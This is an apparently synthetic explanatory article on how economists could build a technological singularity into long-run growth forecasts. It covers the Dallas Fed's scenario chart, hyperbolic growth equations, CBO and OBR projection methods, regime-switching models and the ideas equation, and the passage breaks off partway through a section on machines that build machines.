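# How to include a technological singularity in economic forecasts

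## What a singularity means in economics and why forecasts leave it out

In economics, a technological singularity is a self-reinforcing acceleration of technology so sharp that past trends can no longer be used to predict the economy. Most people who expect one think it will come from artificial intelligence (AI), with machines doing research and production without human workers and so helping to build better machines. Economic forecasts almost never include a singularity. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, published one of the few exceptions in June 2025.

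In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr charted US gross domestic product per head from 1870 to 2024 and added four possible paths to 2050. Gross domestic product is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, and dividing it by population gives the usual rough measure of living standards. An orange line continues the trend of about 1.9 percent growth a year, which held through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity and computers. A green line adds a modest boost from AI. A red line rises steeply to show a "benign" singularity, in which machines become able to produce everything. A purple line falls to zero to show human extinction.

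The AI boost behind the green line is smaller than it sounds. In Wynne and Derr's text, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, while the figure repeated elsewhere, for instance in Thornhill's Financial Times column about the chart, *Who's right about AI*, was growth of 2.1 percent for ten years. The two agree only with generous rounding. Ten years at 2.1 percent instead of 1.9 leaves GDP per head 2 percent above trend; the full 0.3 points leaves it 3 percent above. Wynne and Derr took their boost from the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range that runs up to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.5. The median would have put output about 16 percent above trend after a decade, and the top of the range about 34 percent. The chart therefore leaves out a wide range of outcomes between the green line and the red one.

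Most of the criticism was aimed at the red and purple lines. Wynne and Derr call both "hypothetical" and see little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the political scientist Richey complained that neither line rests on a model, a regression or even a spreadsheet, and that a central bank should not have drawn them. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, quoted in Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, thought the chart lacked a line for a scenario in which AI turns out to be "a damp squib" and the investment boom deflates. *达拉斯联储AI预测图引争议* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reads the red line as heading for $500,000 per person and defended the chart as an honest picture of how little anybody knows.

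Richey is right about the lines. Readers can't debate a curve that has no assumptions behind it, and an invented slope doesn't measure uncertainty, even if it was drawn in good faith. But that isn't a reason to leave the possibility of a singularity off the chart, because a single orange line running smoothly to 2050 also rests on an assumption, that nothing about AI will matter much.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

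Some of the trouble comes from the words "forecast", "projection" and "scenario", which mean different things. A forecast is what somebody expects to happen. A projection carries given trends or policies forward, whether or not its author expects them to last. A scenario is a path that follows from stated assumptions, and it has no probability unless the author attaches one.

By that standard, the orange line is a projection and the green line is a scenario, though Thornhill called the green line a "central forecast". The red and purple lines are illustrations, because they come with a story but nothing that would let a reader work out why the red line turns up shortly after 2027 and not in 2040. A year later, *AI's productivity gains are years away* (Rogelberg, 2026) lost the distinction entirely by describing the chart as "data" showing three outcomes.

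By contrast, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) runs three paths of AI capability through one model of the US economy to 2030 and labels the results modest, substantial and extreme. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. Readers can dispute that figure because they can see the assumptions behind it.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. In practice it stands for technology and for how well firms organise their work. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. In growth accounting, output growth equals TFP growth, plus capital growth times capital's share of income, plus labour growth times the labour share. For example, if capital's share is one third and the labour share is two thirds, and each year capital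 grows 3 percent, hours worked grow 0.6 percent and TFP grows 1.2 percent, then output grows 1.2 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 2.6 percent a year.

Growth per head and the labour share have both stayed roughly constant in industrial countries for a long time. Economists call these regularities the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor, who set them out in 1957. Trammell and Korinek conclude in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), the later version of a survey of growth models, that machines able to do all the work of production would end both regularities, with growth rising sharply and the labour share falling towards zero. Growth accounting gives the intuition. An economy can use its output to make more capital but not more workers, so if capital's share goes to one, growth comes mainly from capital, and the extra output can be used to make still more of it.

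### Four ways growth can change

"AI will raise growth" can mean four quite different things, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones.

The mildest is a one-time rise in the level of output, in which the economy becomes, say, 10 percent richer and then grows at its old rate. The Dallas Fed's green line shows this kind of rise, since the extra growth stops after ten years and leaves only a gap of 2 or 3 percent. Even automating research can end this way. Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that if machines take over some research tasks once and for all, the remaining tasks are hard to do without, and research has diminishing returns, then the people doing the remaining tasks still determine the long-run growth rate.

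A permanently higher growth rate is a much larger claim because the gap compounds. The precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to over 2 percent a year, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020).

In what Aghion and colleagues call a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate keeps rising without limit but is finite on any given date. This happens in their model when machines do every task in producing goods and technology keeps improving at a steady rate. If machines also do all the research, the model gives a finite-time singularity, or Type II explosion, in which output reaches infinity at a definite date. Aghion and colleagues note that the famous predictions mix up the two types. The writer Vernor Vinge seems to have had Type II in mind, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil's date of around 2045 looks more like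 the start of a Type I regime.

The table gives an invented example of each. Output starts at 100 in every row, and growth compounds continuously.

| Path | Year 10 | Year 50 | Year 90 | Year 99 | Growth rate in year 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 2 percent | 122 | 272 | 605 | 724 | 2% |
| One-time 10 percent rise, then 2 percent | 134 | 299 | 665 | 797 | 2% |
| Permanent 3 percent | 135 | 448 | 1,488 | 1,949 | 3% |
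| Rate starts at 2 percent and rises by a hundredth of itself each year | 123 | 366 | 1,853 | 2,944 | 4.9% |
| Finite-time singularity in year 100 | 123 | 400 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 20% |

The first column should worry a forecaster because after ten years, the path that ends in infinity is only at 123, compared with 122 for the steady path, and the one-time improvement is well ahead of both.

### The time to a singularity

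The last row comes from about the simplest equation that has a finite-time singularity in it. Let the growth rate be proportional to the level of output raised to some power e. With Y for output, Y₀ for its starting level and g for the starting growth rate:

growth rate = g × (Y / Y₀)^e

If e is zero, output grows exponentially. If e is above zero, the growth rate rises as output rises, and growth is hyperbolic.

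The date of the singularity takes two steps. When output rises by 1 percent, the growth rate rises by about e percent of itself, so the growth rate is itself growing, at e times its own current value. That means that *one divided by the growth rate* falls by exactly e every year. It starts at 1/g and reaches zero, at which point the growth rate is infinite, after

T = 1 / (e × g) years.

Take g = 2 percent and e = 0.5. One over 0.02 is 50, which falls by half a point a year and runs out after 100 years. After 50 years it is down to 25, so growth is 4 percent. After 90 years it is 5, and growth is 20 percent. The philanthropic foundation Open Philanthropy defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year, and this path crosses that line in year 94, with six years left to run. (The equation that Aghion and colleagues solve for the level of technology gives the same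 formula in other symbols.)

The predicted date of the singularity is very sensitive to e. It is 200 years away if e is 0.25 and 50 years away if e is 1. Early data do little to distinguish these cases, because growth in the worked example rises only from 2 to 2.2 percent after a decade, a change that a single recession would hide. Some researchers have tried to overcome this problem by fitting hyperbolic curves to centuries or millennia of output data.

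Economists don't take the infinity literally. Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules it out, as it rules out exponential growth forever, but that growth could follow the equation for a while, until a shortage of land, energy or something else limits it. In the example, output multiplies a hundredfold between year 90 and year 99, so the equation almost certainly fails during that period, if not well before. The date T is therefore best read as the time by which the equation must have stopped holding, and a forecaster who uses such an equation has to specify the point at which it stops applying.

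A good check on any of these paths is to ask how much richer people will be in 15 years and only then work out the growth rate, as Moll and Imas (2026) suggest in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich. Moll and Imas grant that textbook growth theory allows such rates, and say that a capabilities explosion is already under way, but they doubt that the assumptions needed for double-digit growth will all hold at once. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, which is still more than double the trend.

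### Why forecasters stay with the trend

The obvious reason forecasts leave out a singularity is that extending the past trend has worked. For US growth, that method would have been hard to beat over long periods since 1870. Nordhaus also looked for signs of a break in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which defined a singularity as a boundary that computing and AI cross, after which economic growth accelerates sharply. He argued that reaching it depends on how easily information can replace conventional inputs, and his tests suggested that it was not near.

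His definition is about output, and much of the present talk is about something else. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the singularity has begun. His evidence was AI working at the frontier of mathematics and biology and contributing to its own development. At the US central bank, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found only small effects on aggregate productivity growth so far. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* gives TFP growth since the launch of ChatGPT as 1.11 percent a year, slightly below the historical average of 1.23. These findings are compatible. Science can speed up for some time before GDP does, and the first column of the table is a reminder that flat early numbers rule out very little. (They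 don't count in favour of a singularity either.)

A deeper problem with relying on the trend is that it resulted from a break in earlier growth. As Trammell and Korinek point out, steady exponential growth is a recent anomaly in the longer record, and world growth accelerated with the Industrial Revolution.

In *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, Growiec (2024) argues that standard long-run forecasts, such as the OECD's for world GDP to 2060 and the United Nations' for population to 2100, conservatively extend old trends and implicitly assume that AI will make no significant difference. He has some sympathy with this, since nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive and a central path should average over the uncertainty, but he objects to the narrow bands around that path. He defines transformative AI as AI that outperforms people at every task essential to the economy, and he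 expects it within one to four decades. After that, he thinks, either humanity will die out or growth will speed up by at least a factor of ten. The longer the forecast horizon, the more probable these two outcomes become, so he concludes that the bands should "explode".

The factor of ten comes from comparing world GDP, which doubles every 20 to 30 years, with the world's capacity to store, send and process data, which doubles every two or three. If human thinking limits output and machines replace it, output might grow at the faster rate. That is a reason to take a tenfold acceleration seriously, but it is far from an estimate, because something else could be the limit.

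Growiec suggests tracking separate paths in which transformative AI arrives in 2030, 2040, 2050 or 2060. As a rough illustration, suppose world output is 100 in 2026 and grows 2 percent a year until the AI arrives and 20 percent a year afterwards. If the AI arrives in 2060, output that year is 196, the same as in the baseline. Output in 2060 is about 1,000 if the AI arrives in 2050, about 5,100 if it arrives in 2040, and about 25,700 if it arrives in 2030. Each decade of delay therefore divides 2060 output by about five.

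With these numbers, a central path does not average out the uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80 percent chance of no arrival before 2060, a 10 percent chance of arrival in 2040 and a 10 percent chance of extinction. The median forecast for 2060 is still 196, but the mean is about 660 and a 90 percent band runs from zero to 5,100. A forecaster who publishes only the median can therefore leave out the singularity without changing the result, but people who plan pensions or public debt need the mean and the band.

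Anyone who wants to take up Growiec's suggestion first needs a baseline, which requires knowing how the official projections work and where they fail. The next step is to add an equation with feedback, like the one above but with measurable parts, and then the scarce tasks that slow growth. This gives the shape of the growth path, but the forecaster has to use evidence on AI progress to date it. Each dated path then needs interest rates, wages and public debt that are consistent with it, and a measure of GDP that remains meaningful when prices and products change very fast. Growth history offers a separate estimate of the date, though perhaps not a reliable one. The forecaster can then assign probabilities to the paths, and will need to revise them as new data arrive.

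## How conventional long-run projections are built and where they fail

A forecaster who needs a baseline will usually take an official projection. Most of these projections start with potential output, the most an economy can produce sustainably. Coibion (2018) compared estimates of potential output from several institutions and noted that most public and international bodies get theirs from a production function, an equation that calculates output from labour, capital and TFP.

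The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes long-run projections for the US Congress, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes them for Britain. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that US output will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) projects that British output per hour worked will grow by an average of 1.4 percent a year for 50 years. Neither projection includes a singularity, and each step of the calculation contains an assumption that rules one out.

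### Labour means people

The first step is to project the population and multiply it by the participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. CBO expects the US population to grow by 0.3 percent a year over the next decade (Bove 2026, *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*) and the participation rate to fall from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036. Together these make the labour force grow by about 0.2 percent a year, so about 1.6 points of the 1.8 have to come from higher output per worker. This is a rough calculation, because the adult population doesn't grow at the same rate as the total. In the OBR's projection, the British population peaks at just under 73 million in the mid-2050s, and GDP growth falls from about 1¾ percent a year in the 2030s to 1¼ percent.

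Only people count as labour in this calculation. A machine that takes over someone's whole job counts as capital, with the weight capital had when machines were mostly tools for people to use. This is harmless as long as machines help workers, but it fails in the singularity case, where machines replace workers and a factory can produce the equivalent of more workers.

### Why capital doesn't run away

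The second step turns investment into capital. There is a real feedback here, since more output means more investment, more capital and then more output again. CBO uses what Betz (2025), in *CBO’s Economic Forecast*, describes as a Solow-type growth model, after the economist Robert Solow, and in such a model the feedback fades. The usual production function, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, shows why:

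output = TFP × capital^α × labour^(1−α)

The exponent α (alpha) is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. In a competitive economy it is also capital's share of income, about one third. Suppose TFP grows at rate a and labour at rate n. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so both grow at the same rate g, and the growth accounting from the previous section becomes g = a + αg + (1−α)n. Solving for g gives

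g = a / (1−α) + n

With TFP growth of 1 percent, labour growth of 0.2 percent and a capital share of one third, output grows by 1.7 percent a year. TFP growth contributes 1 point directly and another half point through the investment it makes worthwhile. The effect is similar in the OBR's alternative scenarios, where a 0.8-point cut in TFP growth lowers productivity growth by about 1.2 points and a 0.3-point increase raises it by about 0.4.

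The result depends heavily on α. If capital's share were one half, the same TFP growth would give a final growth rate of 2.2 percent, and if it were nine tenths, 10.2 percent. As the share approaches one, the rate rises without limit. An economy with a share of nine tenths would take many decades to get near its final rate, so the formula is a poor guide to the first few years. Assuming a fixed capital share therefore does much to keep projected growth moderate.

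CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that payroll taxes, which the government collects on wages, will bring in 5.7 percent of GDP in both 2026 and 2036, which gives an idea of how steady labour's share of GDP is assumed to be. This assumption has already caused mild problems. When CBO (2023) reviewed its forecasting record, it listed the decline in labour income as a share of GDP among the main sources of error in its own forecasts and those of others. The OBR discusses a shift from wages to capital caused by AI in connection with tax receipts, separately from its growth projection.

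### Technology from outside the model

For TFP, CBO bases long-run growth on a weighted average of the past 25 years, Betz explains, and then adds separate estimates for policies or economic changes that differ greatly from those of that period. These additions tend to be small. For example, an extra $500 billion in federal infrastructure spending would raise GDP in 2034 by 0.12 percent if the government paid for it by cutting other spending.

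The OBR has TFP growth rising over ten years from 0.8 to 1 percent a year and then staying there into the 2070s. To this it adds about 0.4 points from business capital and between 0.1 and 0.2 from government capital, which gives its long-run productivity trend of 1.5 percent. (The 50-year average is 1.4 because growth starts lower.)

The OECD's *The Long View* (Guillemette and Turner, 2018) projects growth for dozens of economies. In its model, each country's efficiency moves towards a level that depends on its institutions and policies, while the technological frontier advances at a steady rate. Projected world growth slows from about 3½ percent a year to 2 percent in 2060, mainly because the large emerging economies slow down.

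All of these projections take the pace of technology from outside the model. Output could rise tenfold without making TFP grow any faster, so the models lack the feedback loop that defines a singularity, in which better technology raises output and higher output speeds up technology. Averages of past growth also respond slowly to change. Suppose TFP growth jumped from 1.2 to 5 percent a year and, for simplicity, that CBO weighted all 25 years equally. The average would be 1.5 percent after two years and would not reach 3 percent until 12 years after the jump.

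Mason, in *CBO Forecasts*, argues that the production function hardly matters because, with one exception, CBO's results are always very close to a simple extension of the trend in output per worker. If that is right, an official baseline is closer than it seems to the orange line on the Dallas Fed's chart. The production function is still worth having, because it lets a forecaster change the assumptions about labour, capital and technology separately, which a single trend line does not.

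CBO does let research affect TFP. When it estimated the effects of the surge in US immigration, it included an "innovation effect" that grows slowly over ten years as more people work in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. It applied the same effect in reverse when it assessed the House version of the 2025 budget bill, whose immigration provisions would reduce the number of such workers. It also counted tax incentives for private research as raising TFP, because knowledge spreads from one firm to others. But the researchers in these estimates are people, so if an AI system did the work of a thousand engineers, CBO would have to add its effect by hand.

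### The size of the AI adjustment

CBO has made one such addition. According to the think tank AEI, its forecast for 2026 to 2036 adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth because of AI. Bove reports that this makes output in 2036 about 1 percent higher than it would be without AI. In its summary of the outlook, CBO (2026) treats the adoption of generative AI as offsetting the slow growth of the labour supply.

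This looks modest beside what CBO wrote in 2024. In a passage that the House Budget Committee quotes from *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy and the Federal Budget*, the agency suggested that AI could transform society as the steam engine and electrification did. The two views are less contradictory than they sound, because a transformative technology can take several decades to raise productivity noticeably. On the OBR's figures, British output per hour grew by only about 0.5 percent a year between 1801 and 1830, when steam engines were already in use.

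The OBR attributes the 0.2-point rise in TFP growth to the combination of Brexit's fading effects and "a growing effect from AI", and its baseline gives no separate figure for AI. It cites outside estimates of AI's boost to productivity growth that range from under 0.2 to 0.8 points a year.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s, then fades as firms finish adopting the technology. It averages about 0.05 points a year over the 40 years after 2035.

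Estimates of this kind usually multiply the value of the tasks AI can help with by the percentage it saves on each. If AI cuts costs by 15 percent on tasks that make up a tenth of GDP, output rises by about 1.5 percent, which adds roughly 0.15 points to annual growth when spread over ten years. The method is sensible for a known tool, but it fixes the list of tasks in advance. Even if AI did those tasks for nothing, estimated output would rise by only about a tenth. The calculation also treats research, if it includes it at all, as another set of tasks to do more cheaply, so it leaves out any effect of AI on its own improvement.

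Forecasters who find these numbers too low have plenty of precedent for raising them. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects that the US economy will grow by 3.0 percent a year over an 11-year budget period, for reasons that go beyond AI. CBO has also modeled a scenario with productivity growth 0.5 percentage points above its baseline, and The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) treats that scenario as the case in which AI succeeds.

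The next table shows how different additions to annual growth affect output, which starts at 100 in 2026 and grows by 1.8 percent a year without any addition. The additions, in percentage points, are CBO's 0.1, the 0.5 of its alternative, the 0.8 at the top of the range that the OBR cites, and the 3.0 at the top of the Goldman Sachs range that the Dallas Fed used. The last row uses the hyperbolic equation from the previous section, with a starting growth rate of 1.8 percent and an exponent e of one.

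| Path | 2036 | 2060 | 2076 | Growth rate in 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 120 | 183 | 244 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 points added | 121 | 190 | 256 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 points added | 126 | 217 | 312 | 2.3% |
| 0.8 points added | 129 | 239 | 361 | 2.6% |
| 3.0 points added | 160 | 492 | 1,042 | 4.8% |
| Growth rate proportional to output | 122 | 258 | 1,000 | 18% |

With the largest increment, output is close to the hyperbolic path in 2076, but it is 31 percent too high in 2036 and almost twice as high as the hyperbolic path in 2060. By 2076 its growth rate is about a quarter of the hyperbolic rate. The hyperbolic equation reaches infinity in 2081, while the path with the increment keeps growing at 4.8 percent. A forecaster can choose an increment that matches the level of output in any single year, but not the shape of the path, because with a constant increment, growth in one year doesn't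 raise growth in the next.

CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, told a conference in October 2026 that the agency had detected an increase in TFP and that its next forecast, due early in 2027, would incorporate its views on AI and show stronger growth (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Higher recent TFP already raises the 25-year average, so anyone who also treats it as evidence for a larger AI increment risks counting it twice.

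### Error bands that come from the past

A forecaster who leaves the central path alone and hopes that the error band covers the singularity is relying on past data, which determines the width of the band in each of CBO's methods. In its 2023 review, CBO used the typical size of its past errors to estimate a two-thirds chance that growth would average between 0.6 and 3.1 percent. Demirel (2022), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Long-Term Economic Projections*, runs simulations from a statistical model of several economic variables at once. CBO's *Methods for Analyzing the Uncertainty of Economic and Budget Projections* includes a Bayesian vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on the recent values of all the variables, with prior assumptions that stabilize the estimates.

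CBO's current outlook gives a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will grow by an average of 2.7 to 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. If the errors follow a bell curve, the middle of the band is 3.9 percent and one standard deviation is about 1.2 points. Real growth of 4.5 percent a year is in the middle of the range that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline. With inflation at 2 percent, that would mean nominal growth of 6.5 percent, and the chance of growth at least that high under the bell curve is about 2 percent. For real growth of 10 percent a year, the chance is less than one in ten billion.

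CBO doesn't publish the second figure, and nobody there would defend it. It comes from reading the tail of a distribution whose width is based on ordinary recessions and recoveries. The band fairly represents the errors CBO usually makes, but it contains no information about anything else.

The OBR bases its 50-year scenarios on past productivity growth and doesn't assign them probabilities. In the higher scenario TFP grows by 1.3 percent a year, as it did in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis, and in the lower one by 0.2 percent, as it has since 2009. By 2075-76 GDP is almost 17 percent above the baseline in the higher scenario and about 35 percent below it in the lower one. The upside is small even by the standards of published work on AI, since it adds 0.4 points a year to productivity growth, half the most optimistic estimate the OBR cites. The OBR considered an even more optimistic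 scenario based on the post-war boom but rejected it because the conditions of that period, such as the rebuilding, were unusual.

A longer history would help less than one might hope. The OBR divides British productivity growth since 1761 into nine eras, with average rates of −0.1, 0.5, 1.2, 1.8, 0.9, 1.3, 3.8, 2.3 and 0.4 percent a year. Suppose that at the end of each era a forecaster had projected the same rate for the next one. The typical (root mean square) error would have been 1.3 points and the largest 2.5, when the post-war boom followed the slow years between the wars. Putting the typical error around today's projection of 1.4 percent gives a band from about 0.1 to 2.7 percent. This record includes the Industrial Revolution, and the band still stops far short of explosive growth. (The exercise is generous to the forecaster in one way, since historians chose the boundaries of the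 eras with hindsight.)

### What statistical models of breaks can do

Econometricians have long known that the behaviour of economies changes, and have built models of these changes. The best-known is the Markov-switching model, which Hamilton introduced to the study of business cycles in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series and the Business Cycle* (1989). The economy is in one of two regimes, which nobody observes directly, and each quarter it has a fixed chance of switching to the other. Hamilton fitted the model to US output from the early 1950s to 1984. Output grew by about 1.2 percent a quarter in one regime and fell by about 0.4 percent a quarter in the other. An expansion had a 90 percent chance of continuing into the next quarter and a recession about 76 percent, so expansions lasted about ten quarters on average and recessions about four.

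The model also estimates the probability that the economy was in recession in each quarter. These estimates closely matched the official recession dates, even though Hamilton hadn't given the model those dates. A forecaster can use the same method to judge whether growth has moved to a faster regime. The method needs some data from the new regime, so it can detect the shift only after it has begun.

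Hamilton could estimate the recession regime because the data contained seven recessions. The growth rate is estimated from the quarters that look like recession, and the probability of entering a recession from how often recessions begin. If a forecaster adds a third regime for a singularity, the data contain no quarters from which to estimate its growth rate, because the economy has never been in that regime. Growth rates of 5, 50 and 500 percent a year fit the record equally well.

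Historical data constrain the chance of switching slightly better, because the absence of a switch is some evidence. For 150 years of US growth without a switch, the best-fitting annual chance is zero. But if the true chance were 2 percent a year, there would still be about a 5 percent probability of no switch in that time, so a test at the usual 5 percent significance level would only just reject it. A 2 percent annual chance from 2026 gives even odds of a switch by 2060, so the record is compatible with anything from no chance of a switch to even odds by that date. Even this wide range assumes that the chance was the same in 1880 as it is now, which hardly anyone who expects a singularity from AI believes.

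In *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022), Müller, Stock and Watson used GDP per head in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 to project the next hundred years. Their model splits each country's path into a part shared with the rest of the world and a part of its own, and both can drift slowly for decades. Because this drift accumulates, the range of outcomes widens with the horizon and is very wide after a century, even with this much data. The projections were partly meant for estimating the cost of climate change, which requires a range of outcomes rather than a single trend line.

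For a long-run baseline, this is clearly better than a band that copies recent forecast errors. But the amount of drift is estimated from twentieth-century data. The model can produce a century of unusually fast growth through a run of favorable random shocks, whereas in a singularity growth speeds up because output or technology has already risen. None of the model's equations includes that feedback, and if one did, data from 1900 onwards would not be enough to estimate its strength well.

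A forecaster can add a third regime to a switching model by hand, choosing its growth rate and its chance of starting each year. This is a convenient way to run simulations, and it makes the assumption visible. But both numbers have to come from outside the switching model, such as from a growth model with feedback for the rate and expert surveys for the chance.

### The case for the conventional projection

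Forecasters have good answers to some of these complaints, and the best is the historical record. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has been stable at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, the telephone, the car and the computer could each have persuaded a reasonable person that the old trend was over. Another reading of the same record is that great inventions kept growth at 2 percent, and that it would have fallen without them.

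Either way, this is strong evidence that a technology can be important without raising the growth rate, and a good reason to doubt any forecast whose only argument is that AI is important. It is weaker evidence about machines that do research by themselves, since none existed in those 150 years. Electricity and computers made researchers more productive, but people still chose the questions and ran the laboratories. Jones doesn't think the stable record settles the matter and considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. The British eras also show that growth near 2 percent is more a feature of the United States than a general law of economics.

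Forecasters can also argue that a singularity doesn't belong in a central path. In its January update, CBO (2026) says it develops its projections to fall in the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law. An unlikely event hardly moves that middle, just as it hardly moves the median in the previous section's example. A central path also suits CBO's main uses for the forecast, which are projecting the federal budget and estimating what proposed laws would cost. Suppose the agency instead published an average over all outcomes and allowed a 5 percent chance that output in 2060 would be ten times the baseline. The average would be 45 percent above the baseline, and the effect of almost any tax bill would be small compared with the uncertainty about that 5 percent.

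That argument justifies the central projection, but not the range around it or the lack of a separate scenario. When adding a singularity, it is sensible to keep the official path as the baseline but first subtract its AI increment, so that AI isn't counted twice. For CBO, this means starting from about 1.7 percent a year instead of 1.8. The OBR's baseline is harder to adjust because its 0.2 points combine the effects of AI and Brexit, so a forecaster has to guess how to divide them.

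## Adding feedback: equations under which growth can accelerate

To let growth accelerate, a forecaster has to replace the fixed TFP growth rate in the official projections with an equation in which research produces new technology. The forecaster then has to decide who or what does the research.

### The ideas equation

Economists often treat technology as a stock of ideas, meaning designs and instructions that any number of people can use at the same time without using them up. New ideas depend on how much research people do and on how many ideas they already have. With A for the stock of ideas and R for research effort:

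growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of a researcher and only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research effort rises by 1 percent. λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock of ideas grows.

In Paul Romer's 1990 version, β is zero, so a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever, and more researchers should make it grow faster. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) recounts Charles Jones's 1995 objection that this faster growth had not happened. The number of Americans in research rose throughout the twentieth century while growth stayed near 2 percent. Jones therefore made β positive, as most models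 of AI and growth now do.

In Jones's version, growth is steady when research effort rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If research effort grows at n percent a year, this happens when

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × n

As long as the researchers are people, growth settles to a steady rate, because in modern economies better technology makes people richer but doesn't make more of them. If technology grows faster than that rate, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the number of researchers, and progress slows until the two rise at the same rate again.

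Bloom and colleagues estimate that λ/β is about one third for the US economy, a figure that is widely used. The inverse, d = β/λ, is easier to work with. It is the percentage by which research effort must rise for each 1 percent advance in technology to keep progress from slowing. If d is 3.1, TFP growth of 1 percent a year requires research effort to grow by 3.1 percent a year, doubling about every 22 years.

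With only human researchers, the ideas equation implies much slower long-run growth than CBO or the OBR projects. Jones has calculated that population growth accounts for only 0.3 points of the 2 percent annual growth of the past 75 years. The rest came from sources that must eventually run out, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research. A forecaster who adds AI to the equation without adjusting it will therefore be comparing AI with a lower baseline than the official one. The simplest remedy is to choose a path for human research effort that reproduces the official TFP growth before adding machines.

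Klüppel and Knott, whose work Almeida and colleagues discuss, dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. Their estimates amount to a β slightly below zero, and they blame the fall in research productivity on how firms and universities organise research. Taken literally, a negative β would make growth accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers and no AI, which is hard to believe given how steady US growth has been.

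### When machines do the research

Now let machines do all the research while production still needs people. Machines cost money, so how many of them do research depends on output, and output rises with technology. If R is proportional to A times the labour force L, the ideas equation becomes

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(λ−β)

Feedback changes the exponent on A from −β to λ−β. If λ is larger than β, growth is hyperbolic, and λ−β corresponds to the exponent e in the first section's equation. If λ is smaller than β, technology still feeds back into research, but too weakly to keep growth accelerating.

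For the economy as a whole, λ is far too small for growth to accelerate. With λ/β at one third, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of population growth to half of it. They also report a higher estimate of three fifths from Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that researchers' average ability has fallen as more people have gone into research. A company running AI researchers could avoid that decline by copying its best model. With the higher estimate, technology would grow one and a half times as fast as the population, which is much faster but still steady.

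These long-run rates don't show the transition, which could be dramatic. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software becomes as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of these chips had been doubling about every ten months.

Suppose research effort jumps to ten times its baseline path and stays there, with λ equal to 1 and d equal to 3.1. Technology growth jumps from 1 percent a year to 10 percent. After ten years, technology is 48 percent above its baseline path, but its growth has slowed to 3 percent a year. It eventually settles at about 2.1 times the baseline path. A forecaster who saw only the first two years of data could easily mistake this for the start of a singularity.

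Almeida and colleagues used US data to simulate three ways AI might help research, and concluded that growth would explode only under an unlikely combination of parameters. In their first model, AI makes human researchers more productive, and growth can explode only if the population grows. They excluded AI that can do everything a researcher does, calling it "science fiction". Their result is therefore a reasonable guide to AI as a research tool, but leaves open what happens when AI replaces the researchers.

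### Machines that make more machines

The other feedback loop runs through production. If machines can do all the work of making things, including machines, output is simply proportional to capital:

output = A × capital

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. An economy that invests a quarter of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year grows at 0.25 × A − 0.05. If A is 1, the economy grows 20 percent a year without new ideas.

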